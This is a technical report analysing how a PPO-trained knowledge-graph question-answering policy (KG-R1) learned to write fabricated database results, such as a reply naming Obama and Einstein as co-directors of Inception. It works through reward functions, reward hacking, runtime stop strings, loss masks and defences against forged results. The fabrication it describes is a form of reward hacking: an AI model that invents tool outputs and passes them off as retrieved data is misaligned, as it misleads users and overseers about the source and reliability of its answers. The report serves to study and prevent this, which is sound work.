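# How a policy trained with PPO comes to fabricate information that a learned critic accepts

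## Background: training a language model to use outside information

Developers can train a language model to look up outside information. The model writes a query, a surrounding program sends it to a search engine or database, and the program pastes the reply into the text for the model to read. Developers often teach this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its attempts. Sometimes the training produces a model that writes the reply itself after writing the query, and the attempt is scored as though a lookup had taken place.

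*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced the question-answering system KG-R1, gives an example of a model fabricating database results. Asked who directed the film *Inception*, the model writes a database query for the director. In a normal run, the database returns Christopher Nolan. In the faulty run, the model wrote its own result in the database's format, listing Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. It then answered that Nolan was the director and the other four were co-directors. The paper classes this as reward hacking and adds that the "critic model" could not distinguish the invented text from real data. How much this explains the fabrication depends on what a critic does in this kind of training.

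### Policy, trajectory and reward

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next token. A *trajectory* is the full text of one attempt at a task, with the prompt, the model's writing and any tool results in order. A *reward function* turns the trajectory into a number. It may be a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer against an answer key, or a trained network.

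Training then repeats a cycle for thousands of batches or more. The policy produces a batch of trajectories by sampling from its probabilities, so one question yields several different attempts. The reward function scores them, an optimiser changes the model's weights slightly, and the changed model produces the next batch. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) writes the weight change as the product of the direction that would make a chosen token more likely and a number for how good the choice turned out to be. This number is usually the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action did than expected. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

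No step in this cycle checks why an attempt scored well. The updates strengthen any writing habit that tends to precede high scores, whether it is careful searching or something the designer would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

KG-R1's fabrications appeared under the reinforcement learning algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for reinforcement learning in general, well before it was used on chatbots. PPO makes several passes of optimisation over each batch, which saves data but risks changing the policy too much based on a few samples. It therefore limits each update. Once an action's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set proportion, say 20 per cent, moving it further does not improve the objective. The original experiments tested this limit on seven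 simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The version with the limit averaged 0.82. The version without it averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended up much worse than the random policy it had started from.

PPO usually trains a second network alongside the policy, called the *value critic*. Given a partial trajectory, the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. It is trained to minimize the squared error between its prediction and a target computed from the rewards received. An outcome counts as "better than expected" when it exceeds the critic's prediction.

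### Retrieval and knowledge graphs

In the textbook setting for chatbots, as Lambert describes it, the policy has almost no environment. A prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes one response, the response gets a score, and the episode ends. The model wrote everything after the prompt, so there is no need to separate its text from text that came from elsewhere.

Retrieval-augmented generation, the older way of giving a model outside text, typically runs one search on the user's question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model starts writing. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to search in the middle of their reasoning, and treated the search engine as part of the environment. The policy writes a query between two markers. When the surrounding program detects the closing marker, it runs the search, wraps the results in another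 pair of markers, appends them to the trajectory and lets the policy continue. The loop ends when the policy gives a final answer or reaches its limit on actions. The trajectory therefore contains both text the policy wrote and text the program inserted. A passage's *provenance* is the record of which of the two put it there, and the wording alone need not reveal it.

KG-R1 works the same way, but with a *knowledge graph* in place of a search engine. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity. In the paper's illustration, one triple links Springfield to Illinois by the relation "capital of". Springfield is the head of that triple and Illinois is the tail. The database server offers four operations, each of which moves a single step. Two list the relations that leave an entity or arrive at it. The other two follow a named relation from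 an entity, forwards or backwards, to the entities at the other end.

Longer questions need several steps. To find the capital of the state whose largest city is Chicago, the policy can follow "located in state" from Chicago to Illinois, then ask for the head of the "capital of" relation whose tail is Illinois. The server returns Springfield. Each step leaves a query and a reply in the trajectory, so a reader can check the path against the graph. The paper gives this as a reason to use knowledge graphs, since their facts are structured and verifiable and reduce a model's tendency to make things up. If the policy writes a reply itself, the trajectory still looks like a path through the graph, but that reply didn't come from the graph.

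The format also makes scoring easy, since every question comes with a list of correct entities. KG-R1's reward includes one point for a correct final answer and another if any correct entity appears in the retrieved information.

### Three meanings of "critic"

People use "critic" loosely for at least three kinds of network that evaluate a policy's text: value critics, reward models and language models acting as judges. This report uses *learned evaluator* for any of them, but they do different jobs, and the differences matter a good deal.

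A *reward model* sets the reward. Developers usually train it on human preferences between pairs of responses, then hold it fixed while the policy trains. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines a reward model as one that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the quality of the whole response. Training maximises that number, so if the reward model overrates confident nonsense, training pushes the policy towards producing it.

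A language model acting as a *judge* is typically a general-purpose model with instructions to assess text. In a well-known example that Lambert reproduces, the judge is instructed to compare two answers, explain its view, and choose one or declare a tie. A judge serves as a reward model if developers use its verdicts in training, but it has no influence on the policy if they use it only to grade finished systems. The KG-R1 paper used GPT-4o-mini only for grading, to match the answers of some comparison systems to the answer key.

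The value critic predicts the reward but does not determine it. The PPO runs by Jin and colleagues illustrate this clearly because they use a value critic and no reward model. The reward is an exact string match between the policy's final answer and the reference answer. Jin and colleagues deliberately avoided trained reward models, partly to save resources and partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward. If a random-number generator replaced their value critic, each finished trajectory would still receive the reward it received before. Training would probably go badly because the advantages would be full of noise, but its aim would be unchanged, whereas replacing a reward model with a random-number generator would destroy that aim.

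A single run can contain both, which helps explain why they are confused. Lambert counts four networks when PPO trains a chatbot on human preferences: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting policy that keeps the new one from drifting too far, and the value function. The terms are also used inconsistently. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, first uses "reward model" broadly enough to include fixed rules and program compilers, and notes that others call the same thing a verifier or an evaluator. It later describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that KG-R1 normally uses, as avoiding "the reward and value model of PPO". That is true of the rule-scored systems in which GRPO became popular, but the algorithm itself removes only the value critic, replacing it with the average score of a group of attempts at the same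 question. It still needs a source for those scores, such as a reward model or fixed rules.

In the KG-R1 PPO run that produced the *Inception* example, the critic was a value critic and the reward came from rules, so the critic cannot have rewarded the invented database reply. If it contributed to the failure, it did so through its estimates of expected reward, which PPO uses to compute the advantage.

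### Reward hacking

The paper calls this failure reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the term using a true reward function, which scores what the designer wants, and a proxy, which training maximises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

To ask when this can happen, they compare policies in pairs. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same quantity under the other. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

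$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the robot's eight possible choices of rooms. Omitting something from a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but knowing when requires a calculation.

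The abstract of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al.) states that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A corollary in the paper also allows the case where both functions rank every policy in the same order. Neither case helps a designer much, because a constant reward gives training no direction, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is what the designer lacks.

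The proof is short if policies may flip a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Take one policy that is best under both and another that is worst under both, and consider mixtures that play the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Any policy $\pi$ ties with exactly one mixture under the first function, at $\lambda = \alpha$, and exactly one under the second, at $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture halfway between them would be better than $\pi$ under one function and worse under the other, so the pair would be hackable. Therefore $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies the same way. The result also holds for policies that cannot remember the coin flip, but the proof is longer.

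The theorem has limits that bear on language models. For any finite set of policies with some variety in behaviour, the paper proves that non-trivial unhackable pairs exist. A language model chooses tokens at random, so it does not fit the finite case well, but a network of fixed size cannot represent every policy either, and the paper does not settle all the cases between a finite set and the set of all policies. The paper also stresses that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking, because training may never reach the policies that would expose the gap between the two rewards.

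Retrieval offers an easy example of a hackable pair. Suppose a rule checks only final answers, but the designer wants answers based on real lookups. One policy invents its database replies and guesses well, while another looks everything up and occasionally misreads what it finds. The rule may well rank the first policy higher, although the designer prefers the second.

### Fabrication, error and deception

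A *fabricated result* is text that the policy wrote in the form of a tool result or source when there was no such result or source. Unlike an ordinary factual error, such as naming the wrong director of a film from memory, a fabricated result is a false claim about where the information came from, even if the information is correct. If the invented block in the *Inception* example had listed only Christopher Nolan, the answer would have been correct, but the result would still have been fabricated. A policy that repeats a mistake from a real database has not fabricated anything.

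"Fabricate" does not imply deception here, meaning an attempt to make someone believe something one knows is untrue. Training can produce fabrication without the model planning it, although the KG-R1 paper suggests a plan when it describes its model as fabricating content "to earn reward". PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, so a policy can drift into writing database replies itself without any internal representation of a critic, a scorer or a reader whom the text might mislead. Some trained model might have such a representation, but a printed trajectory is not enough to establish that. It would take evidence about the model's internal workings, or about how its behaviour changes when the chance of detection changes.

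## The KG-R1 experiment: invented database results under PPO

The *Inception* example comes from an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. The KG-R1 team normally trains with GRPO but replaced it with PPO for this ablation. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* reports the result in a short paragraph, a table row, a training curve and one example in the appendix. That is little evidence for such a striking explanation, so the details of the set-up matter.

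### The system and its rewards

The policy is Qwen2.5-3B-it, a model with about three billion parameters that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The KG-R1 team trained it on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph. WebQSP has 3,098 training questions and 1,639 test questions, most of which need one or two steps through the graph. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 24,649 training questions and 3,531 test questions. These require combining more facts, such as when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series.

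The policy gets at most five turns per question. In each turn it writes its reasoning and then either a final answer or a query using one of the four single-step operations.

For each question, the server searches only a small graph, which the team cut out of Freebase by starting from the entities in the question and the correct answers and expanding outwards by up to two steps. It matches the names in a query letter for letter, so a query about "Barack Obamaa" returns an error message, as does one with a misnamed relation, a missing argument or no matching facts. The error message goes into the trajectory where the result would have gone. A real query can therefore fail in many ways, especially early in training, while a result that the policy writes for itself never comes back as an error.

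The reward has two parts. *Turn rewards* score each step. With the default weights, a turn earns 0.5 if it contains reasoning and a well-formed action, and another 0.5 if the query gets a valid, non-empty reply from the server. The last turn can earn 0.5 for putting the final answer in the right format. The *global reward*, for the whole attempt, adds up the points for the final answer and for retrieving a correct entity. Written out,

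$$r_t = 0.5\,v_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{query}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{answer format}}, \qquad R = s_{\text{answer}} + v_{\text{retrieval}},$$

where each $v$ is 0 or 1 and $s_{\text{answer}}$ lies between 0 and 1.

The training program credits turn $t$ with $G_t = r_t + \lambda R$, where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. Under GRPO, the policy makes 16 attempts at each question, and the program pools the turns from all of them. Each turn's advantage is its credit minus the pool's average credit, divided by the pool's standard deviation. A sound query can get more credit than a malformed one from the same attempt, even though they share the global reward $R$.

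### The published example

The appendix shows the question about *Inception* in two columns, one for a normal run and one for the PPO policy. Both start with the same query, which calls the operation for finding head entities with Freebase's "directed by" relation and the film's name. In the normal column, the reply restates the query and gives Christopher Nolan's name and Freebase identifier. The PPO policy's block restates the query in the same words, then lists its five names without identifiers.

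The two blocks differ only in the names and the missing identifier. A reader could not have detected the invention from the missing identifier, because real replies elsewhere in the appendix, such as a list of Victoria Beckham's children, also lack identifiers. But any reader who knows that Albert Einstein died in 1955 can tell from the content that it was invented.

The policy could learn the format of database results from both its prompt and its training. The prompt in the project's code repository, *KG-R1*, states that results will appear between a pair of "information" markers, and each successful query during training gives another example. The policy can write such a block itself only if the surrounding program's stop strings, which set where generation halts, allow it. Training then reinforces those tokens only if the loss mask, which sets which tokens count toward the loss, includes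 them.

Some details suggest that the team simplified the example or wrote it by hand. The paper defines the head-entity operation as returning the entities from which a relation leads *to* the named entity. Freebase's "directed by" relation leads from a film to its director, so the printed query would look up films that *Inception* directed. A server that worked as described would have found nothing and returned an error. The arguments are also in the reverse of the order given in the policy's instructions, and neither column's answer is between the markers that the scoring program looks for.

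So even the "normal" column is hard to read as a literal log. This is no reason to doubt that the failure happened, but the example can only illustrate the kind of behavior the team saw. The paper does not report how often the PPO policy wrote its own results, when in training this began, or how often the invented entities were correct.

### What the invented list would earn

The first version of the paper (2025) describes the policy as fabricating results "to earn reward". The PPO run had no turn rewards, so an attempt's total reward was the global reward, which is the answer score plus the retrieval bonus. Whether fabrication earned reward depends on how the program computed those two terms, and the paper leaves some doubt about both.

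The first version and the ICLR 2026 submission, a copy of the paper under review at a machine learning conference, use F1 as the answer score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the given names that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct names that the answer gives). If there is one correct name and the policy lists it among $k$ names, precision is $1/k$ and recall is 1, so

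$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{k} \cdot 1}{\tfrac{1}{k} + 1} = \frac{2}{k+1}.$$

Nolan alone scores 1, and a list of five names that includes Nolan scores 1/3. The revised version (2026) instead has a yes-or-no hit score in its main equation, though its appendix still refers to F1. If a hit only requires the correct name to appear somewhere in the answer, the list of five scores as much as Nolan alone. The repository's training script for CWQ has "f1" in its file name, which is weak evidence that it computes F1.

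The retrieval bonus is even less clear. It gives one point if a correct entity appears in the retrieved information "along the executed reasoning path". "Executed" suggests queries that the server really ran, which a scoring program could check in the server's log. But the program could instead scan the finished transcript for text between information markers, and then a block the policy wrote itself would count.

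The possible totals for the *Inception* question are as follows. "Inclusion" is the hit score, and "transcript" and "log" are the two places the program might read the bonus from.

| What the policy does | Inclusion, transcript | Inclusion, log | F1, transcript | F1, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves Nolan, answers Nolan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gets an error, gives no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets an error, answers Nolan from memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
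| Invents the list of five, answers with all five | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Invents the list of five, answers Nolan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Inventing a result never scores higher than a successful lookup. It always scores higher than admitting failure, but so does guessing from memory without inventing a result. Comparing the third row with the last isolates the effect of the fake result, because the policy gives the same answer with and without the invented block. The block earns one point if the program determines the bonus from the transcript, and nothing if it uses the log. The claim that the policy fabricated results to earn reward therefore holds only if the program uses the transcript, or if fabrication earned reward in some other way that the paper does not describe.

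Successful lookups are not guaranteed, so it is worth asking when invention would pay better on average. Let $s$ be the chance that an honest policy finds the answer within its five turns, and $g$ the chance that its best guess from memory is right. If the honest policy guesses whenever its lookups fail, it expects $2s + (1-s)g$. A policy that skips the lookup and writes its guess into an invented block expects $g$ if the program reads the log, which is never more than the honest policy gets. If the program reads the transcript, it expects $2g$, and invention comes out ahead when

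$$s < \frac{g}{2-g}.$$

The first version gives a rough value for $g$. Without any database, Qwen2.5-3B-it correctly answered 46.6 per cent of WebQSP questions and 21.1 per cent of CWQ questions. The policy would then gain by inventing results if lookups succeeded less than about 30 per cent of the time on WebQSP, or less than about 12 per cent on CWQ. A small model that has to match names letter for letter might well start training below the WebQSP threshold. These figures are rough, since a language model judged the no-database answers and the calculation assumes that memory works equally well on the questions where lookups fail. Still, they show how the policy could gain by inventing results early in training and stop gaining once it had learned to query properly, provided that it kept querying long enough to learn.

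The reward calculation doesn't explain why the policy included Barack Obama in its answer. Under F1, adding four wrong names lowers the score by two thirds of a point, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward would answer with Nolan alone. Under the inclusion score, the extra names make no difference. They look more like the output of a policy that had started to degenerate than of one that had learned to exploit the reward well, though one tidied example isn't enough to be sure.

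### The first version and the revised version

The paper's account of the PPO run changed considerably between versions. The table gives Hits@1, the percentage of test questions for which the system returned a correct answer, for the three relevant runs.

| Run | WebQSP, first version | WebQSP, revised | CWQ, first version | CWQ, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all rewards | 84.3 | 82.75 | 69.7 | 65.31 |
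| GRPO, no turn rewards | 76.0 | 69.29 | 52.9 | 52.03 |
| PPO, no turn rewards | 0.0 | 59.62 | 0.0 | 35.66 |

In the first version, PPO scored 0.0 on every metric on both datasets, and according to a footnote, the training crashed. According to the main text, training collapsed because the value critic, itself a Qwen2.5-3B model, "cannot distinguish genuine KG retrievals from hallucinations", which made its advantage estimates unstable. The team took this as an argument for methods like GRPO that compare attempts with one another.

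The zeros are odd evidence for this story. The hit score counts an answer as correct if it names Nolan among the directors, even if the policy invented the database reply. Without a database, the untrained model still answered nearly half of the WebQSP questions correctly. A score of exactly zero means either that the run had stopped producing answers the program could read, or that the team entered a zero because there was no usable final model. In both cases the zero reflects the crash, and fabrication may have come before the crash without causing it.

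The claim about the critic is also not supported by any measurement. Comparing the critic's predictions for real and invented results would test it, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. Even if the critic failed to distinguish the two, that would not necessarily be an error, because equal predictions would be correct if both earned the same reward.

Training can also collapse without a critic. In the same ablation table, the larger Qwen2.5-7B-it, trained with GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed after around 350 updates on WebQSP and around 200 on CWQ. The team attributed this to the policy changing too fast and its choices narrowing, and reported the best scores from before the collapse. The PPO run could have collapsed for similar reasons, regardless of what its critic could distinguish.

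The revised version reports no zeros. PPO reached 59.62 on WebQSP and 35.66 on CWQ, far behind GRPO but clearly a working system. The GRPO scores also changed, which suggests the team reran or rescored the ablations as a group. They may have trained PPO again or scored an earlier checkpoint, as they did for the 7B model. The sentence blaming the critic is gone from the main text, but a table caption in the appendix still describes the critic as unable to tell the fake information from real data. That explanation is now largely unnecessary, because the results no longer include the total collapse it was meant to explain.

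We can't tell from the new scores how much the PPO policy fabricated. The first version reports that a GRPO run without the retrieval bonus scored 57.7 Hits@1 on WebQSP, close to PPO's later 59.62. The information retrieved in that run contained a correct entity for only 18.6 per cent of questions, so at least 39 per cent of the answers must have been right without one, presumably from memory. A score near 60 on WebQSP is compatible with mediocre searching, guessing and a great deal of invention.

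### The missing turn rewards

The PPO run also differed from the default in its reward, since the team set the weight on turn rewards to zero, according to the appendix. Comparing it with default GRPO therefore mixes two changes. In the revised version, PPO scores 23.13 points lower than default GRPO on WebQSP and 29.65 lower on CWQ, but GRPO without turn rewards also scores lower than the default, by 13.46 and 13.28 points. A fairer measure of the change of algorithm is the gap between the two runs without turn rewards, where PPO trails GRPO by 9.67 points on WebQSP and 16.37 on CWQ.

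The gap is too large to come from an unlucky choice of questions, since with 1,639 test questions the sampling error on a score near 60 is only about 1.2 points. It might still come from an unlucky training run, because the paper shows repeat runs with different random seeds only for the default GRPO configuration.

The smaller gaps also come close to isolating the critic's effect. Without turn rewards, $G_t = \lambda R$ for every turn, so GRPO no longer gives separate credit to good and bad steps within an attempt. The two methods then differ mainly in whether they compare an attempt with the average of its group or with a critic's prediction. But some of the gap may come from tuning, because the team chose its own settings for GRPO and ran PPO with the defaults of VERL, their training library. The comparison also holds only for training without turn rewards, and PPO might gain more or less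 than GRPO if they were restored.

The missing turn rewards may matter more for the fabrication than one would infer from the scores. The query check is the only part of the reward that the paper explicitly defines by the server's reply to the action. It adds half a point for each turn in which the server returns something valid, and a policy can't earn that by writing the reply itself unless the program treats that text as the server's. With the check switched off, the PPO policy got no direct reward for a working query at each step, which could have contributed as much to the fabrications as PPO did.

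Some evidence suggests that the reward does not fully explain the invented results. In the first version, GRPO without turn rewards still had a correct entity in its retrieved information for 68.1 per cent of WebQSP questions, down from 76.8, and for 44.7 per cent of CWQ questions, down from 51.4. The team reports no invented results from that run. If the retrieval rate counts only what the server returned, then removing turn rewards is not enough on its own to make a policy stop doing real lookups. If the rate counts anything between information markers, it could also include invented results, and this evidence is weaker.

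A PPO run with turn rewards on would separate these explanations, but the paper does not include one. If the fabrications disappeared, the reward would be the most likely cause. If they persisted at a similar rate, PPO or its settings would be more likely. The experiment looks feasible, since the default run took 400 updates on four H100 GPUs and the repository's description lists support for both algorithms.

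## How model-written text takes the place of a tool result

A real tool result and a fabricated one are both strings of tokens in a trajectory. The *runtime*, the program that controls when the policy stops writing and what text comes next, separates them. If the KG-R1 policy wrote the database reply in the *Inception* example, the runtime must have allowed this, though reinforcement learning may have made the policy more likely to do it.

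### One turn, token by token

In the pseudocode that Jin and colleagues give for Search-R1, the runtime stops sampling when the policy writes a closing search tag, a closing answer tag, or the end-of-text token. If the segment just written contains a pair of search tags, the runtime runs the query and appends the result between information tags. If it contains a pair of answer tags, the attempt ends. If it contains neither, the runtime appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the policy tries again. The policy gets four such actions per question by default.

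Sampling must stop after the closing search tag, because a language model does not wait for a reply on its own, and the most likely text after a query is often a result. If sampling continues, the policy can open an information tag and fill it with plausible names or passages, since the prompt and any earlier replies have shown it the format. It can do this without being rewarded for it, because language models ordinarily continue a text in its established format.

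### Where the loop fails

The simplest fault is a missing stop string. Without one, the policy writes the query, the tool's reply and the answer in a single generation. If the runtime checks for an answer first, the attempt ends without a lookup. If it checks for a query first, as in the Search-R1 pseudocode, it runs the query and appends the real result after the policy has invented one and answered from it.

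A stop string can also be present but wrong. The prompt in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* tells the policy to put queries between "kg-query" tags, while the prompt in the *KG-R1* repository uses "search" tags. Either tag works, but a stop string written for one will never match the other. There is no evidence that the PPO run had this fault, but such a mismatch in a configuration file would be enough to produce the published example, in which an invented reply follows a well-formed query.

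A smaller problem is that the runtime may stop the policy too late. The Search-R1 pseudocode treats a closing tag as one token, but many vocabularies have no single token for it, so the policy writes the tag in several. The last one may also contain the start of the next text, such as a line break, so a runtime that looks for the tag in the decoded text has to cut off anything after it. If the runtime samples a long stretch before searching for the tag, the policy may already have written a whole fabricated result, which is harmless only if the runtime cuts the text directly after the tag.

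These repairs don't help if the policy writes a result without finishing a query. The Search-R1 pseudocode doesn't stop generation at an opening information tag, so a policy could write its own information block and answer from it. The runtime would find a complete answer and end the attempt, and the exact-match reward would score that answer as usual. The policy could also open an information tag inside an unfinished query, and the runtime would then send the invented text to the search engine as part of the query.

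In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to search Wikipedia. One problem they met was a model that fabricated document blocks without first writing a query. Their main algorithm was a modified Reinforce++, which they compared with GRPO, and neither uses a value critic. A policy can therefore start inventing tool results without a critic, which weakens the KG-R1 team's explanation of its own case. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or in which model, so it cannot show whether a critic makes fabrication more common.

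Parsers can also introduce errors. Search-R1's runtime looks for a query only in the newest segment, but a parser that searches the whole transcript can pick up text from the wrong source. The prompt, for example, contains a sample answer, "xxx", between answer tags. It also mentions the two information tags with the word "and" between them, so a careless pattern match would return "and" as a retrieved passage. A web page that contains answer tags could cause the same kind of error.

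Automatic closing of tags is harder to assess because the KG-R1 appendix lists "auto-closure" among its server's features without explaining what the server closes. If the feature only completes the server's own blocks, it is harmless. But a runtime that closes any open information tag would produce a properly formed block even when the policy reaches its length limit halfway through an invented result. If the runtime instead leaves the tag open and appends a real result, a parser may treat everything from the policy's opening tag to the runtime's closing tag as one result, part invented and part real.

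### The loss mask

After an attempt, the optimiser has to know which tokens to learn from. The loss mask assigns each token a number $m_t$, which is 1 if the policy sampled the token and 0 if the runtime inserted it. With the mask, the PPO objective for one trajectory is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and $\rho_t$ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch. The constant $\epsilon$ limits the size of each update and was 0.2 in the Search-R1 runs. A token with $m_t = 0$ is excluded from both sums.

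Without a mask, training on a successful attempt would make every token in it more likely, including the passages from the search engine. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), which trains small models to search, gives this as a reason for masking, since the model would otherwise learn to generate external content instead of learning when and how to search. An unmasked run could therefore train a policy to write tool results even if every attempt in the batch used the tool honestly.

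This definition of the mask depends on where each token came from. A programmer might instead build the mask from tags, assigning 0 to everything from an opening information tag through its closing tag and 1 to the rest. Both methods give search results the same mask values as long as only the runtime writes information tags. The ten-token trajectory below, which counts each tag as one token, shows what happens when the policy writes them too.

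| Token | Provenance mask, real result | Provenance mask, fabricated result | Tag mask, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search tag opens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. "director" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. "Inception" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Search tag closes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Information tag opens | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. "Nolan" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Information tag closes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Answer tag opens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
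| 9. "Nolan" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10. Answer tag closes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose every token has an advantage of +1 and the policy has not changed yet, so every $\rho_t$ is 1. With a real result, both masks spread the update over the seven tokens the policy wrote. With a fabricated result, the provenance mask spreads it over all ten, and three tenths of the weight raises the fabricated block's probability. If the advantage is −1, the same three tenths lowers it. The tag mask gives the block no weight in either case.

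If the reward favors fabrication, the tag mask keeps training from directly strengthening the invented text, but training still strengthens the answer that the policy gave after reading that text. The mask also blocks correction, because a penalty for fabricating falls on the query and the answer, and the query may have been good. Jin and colleagues also apply their mask to the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. If a tag mask did the same, nothing would directly restrain the policy inside a fabricated block.

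The problem gets worse if the mask covers only the text between the information tags and leaves the tags themselves at 1. In an honest attempt, the runtime wrote token 5, the opening information tag, but a positive advantage would now train the policy to write that tag itself right after its query. The stop string would normally hide this habit, but it could show up if someone changed the stop string.

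The masks also differ on text that the runtime inserts without tags. Search-R1's "Let me rethink" sentence reads like the policy's own writing and sits outside any information tags, so a tag mask would train the policy to write it. A provenance mask sets the sentence's tokens to 0, which excludes them from the loss.

*SSRL* (2025) tested a tag mask on results that the policy wrote itself. The policy answers its own queries from memory, so it fills the information blocks by design. *SSRL* compared masking every token between the information tags with training on the complete trajectory, and found that masking improved performance. The policy could therefore keep producing result blocks, and answer better, without any direct training on their contents. A developer shouldn't expect a tag mask to make unwanted fabrication disappear.

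The KG-R1 objective also multiplies each token's advantage by a mask, but the paper does not define which tokens get a 0. It is therefore unclear whether PPO directly reinforced the invented names or only the text around them.

### What masking does for accuracy

Jin and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with PPO, with and without the mask on retrieved tokens, and tested them on seven question-answering datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

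| Dataset | 7B, masked | 7B, unmasked | 3B, masked | 3B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48.0 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 |
| TriviaQA | 63.8 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 48.4 |
| PopQA | 45.7 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| 2Wiki | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| Musique | 19.6 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Average | 43.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 26.2 |

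Masking raised the average by 8.8 points for the 7B model and 4.1 for the 3B model. The paper describes the gain as consistent, which is true of the 7B model, but the 3B model did slightly better without masking on Musique and Bamboogle. Both 3B versions scored so low on those datasets that the reversals probably mean little.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction. It trained LLaMA-3.2-3B with a fine-tuned language model that simulated a search engine by writing the documents, and masked those documents because the policy had not written them. The average score was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it. Scores were higher with the mask on five of the seven datasets and unchanged on the other two.

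These experiments are good evidence that masking improves answers, but much weaker evidence about fabrication, because neither paper reports how often the policies wrote their own search results. The unmasked models might have scored worse because they invented passages, or because training on thousands of search-engine tokens added noise to the updates, which is ZeroSearch's explanation. Counting the result blocks that didn't come from a search would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

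### Keeping forged results out

The easiest defence is to add the opening information tag to the list of stop strings. The runtime can then halt the policy as soon as it starts to write a result, whether or not a query came before, and either delete the tag and let the policy try again or end the attempt. The list has to cover the exact tags in the prompt and variants that the parser would accept, such as a tag with an extra space.

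Reserved tokens are a stronger safeguard. The developer adds the result tags to the vocabulary as single tokens and sets their probability to zero whenever the policy is writing, so only the runtime can insert them. Making a tag a special token does not by itself stop the policy from writing it. Song and colleagues made their document tags special tokens, but they describe masking in training and do not mention a ban during sampling.

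Even with a ban, the policy could spell out something that looks like the tag using ordinary characters, so the parser has to look for the reserved token's number in the vocabulary and ignore lookalike strings. When the runtime inserts a web page that contains the tag as plain text, it also has to keep that text from being converted into the reserved token.

The training calculation must also include the ban. If the policy would have chosen the banned token with probability 0.2, the ban divides every other token's probability by 0.8, making each one 25 per cent more likely. If the sampler records these raised probabilities and the optimiser compares them with the policy's unbanned ones, $\rho_t$ starts at 0.8 before any learning, which is already the lower edge of the range that PPO allows with $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the banned token's probability were larger, PPO would stop lowering the probability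 of tokens that did worse than expected at that point.

A runtime can also check the policy's text for result tags and either strip the forged block or reject the attempt. If it strips the block, it should also remove everything the policy wrote afterward, because that text was generated with the forged block in context. Stripping keeps the transcript clean but does not train the policy to stop forging results. Rejecting the attempt with a penalty does train it to stop, provided the loss mask does not exclude the forged tokens.

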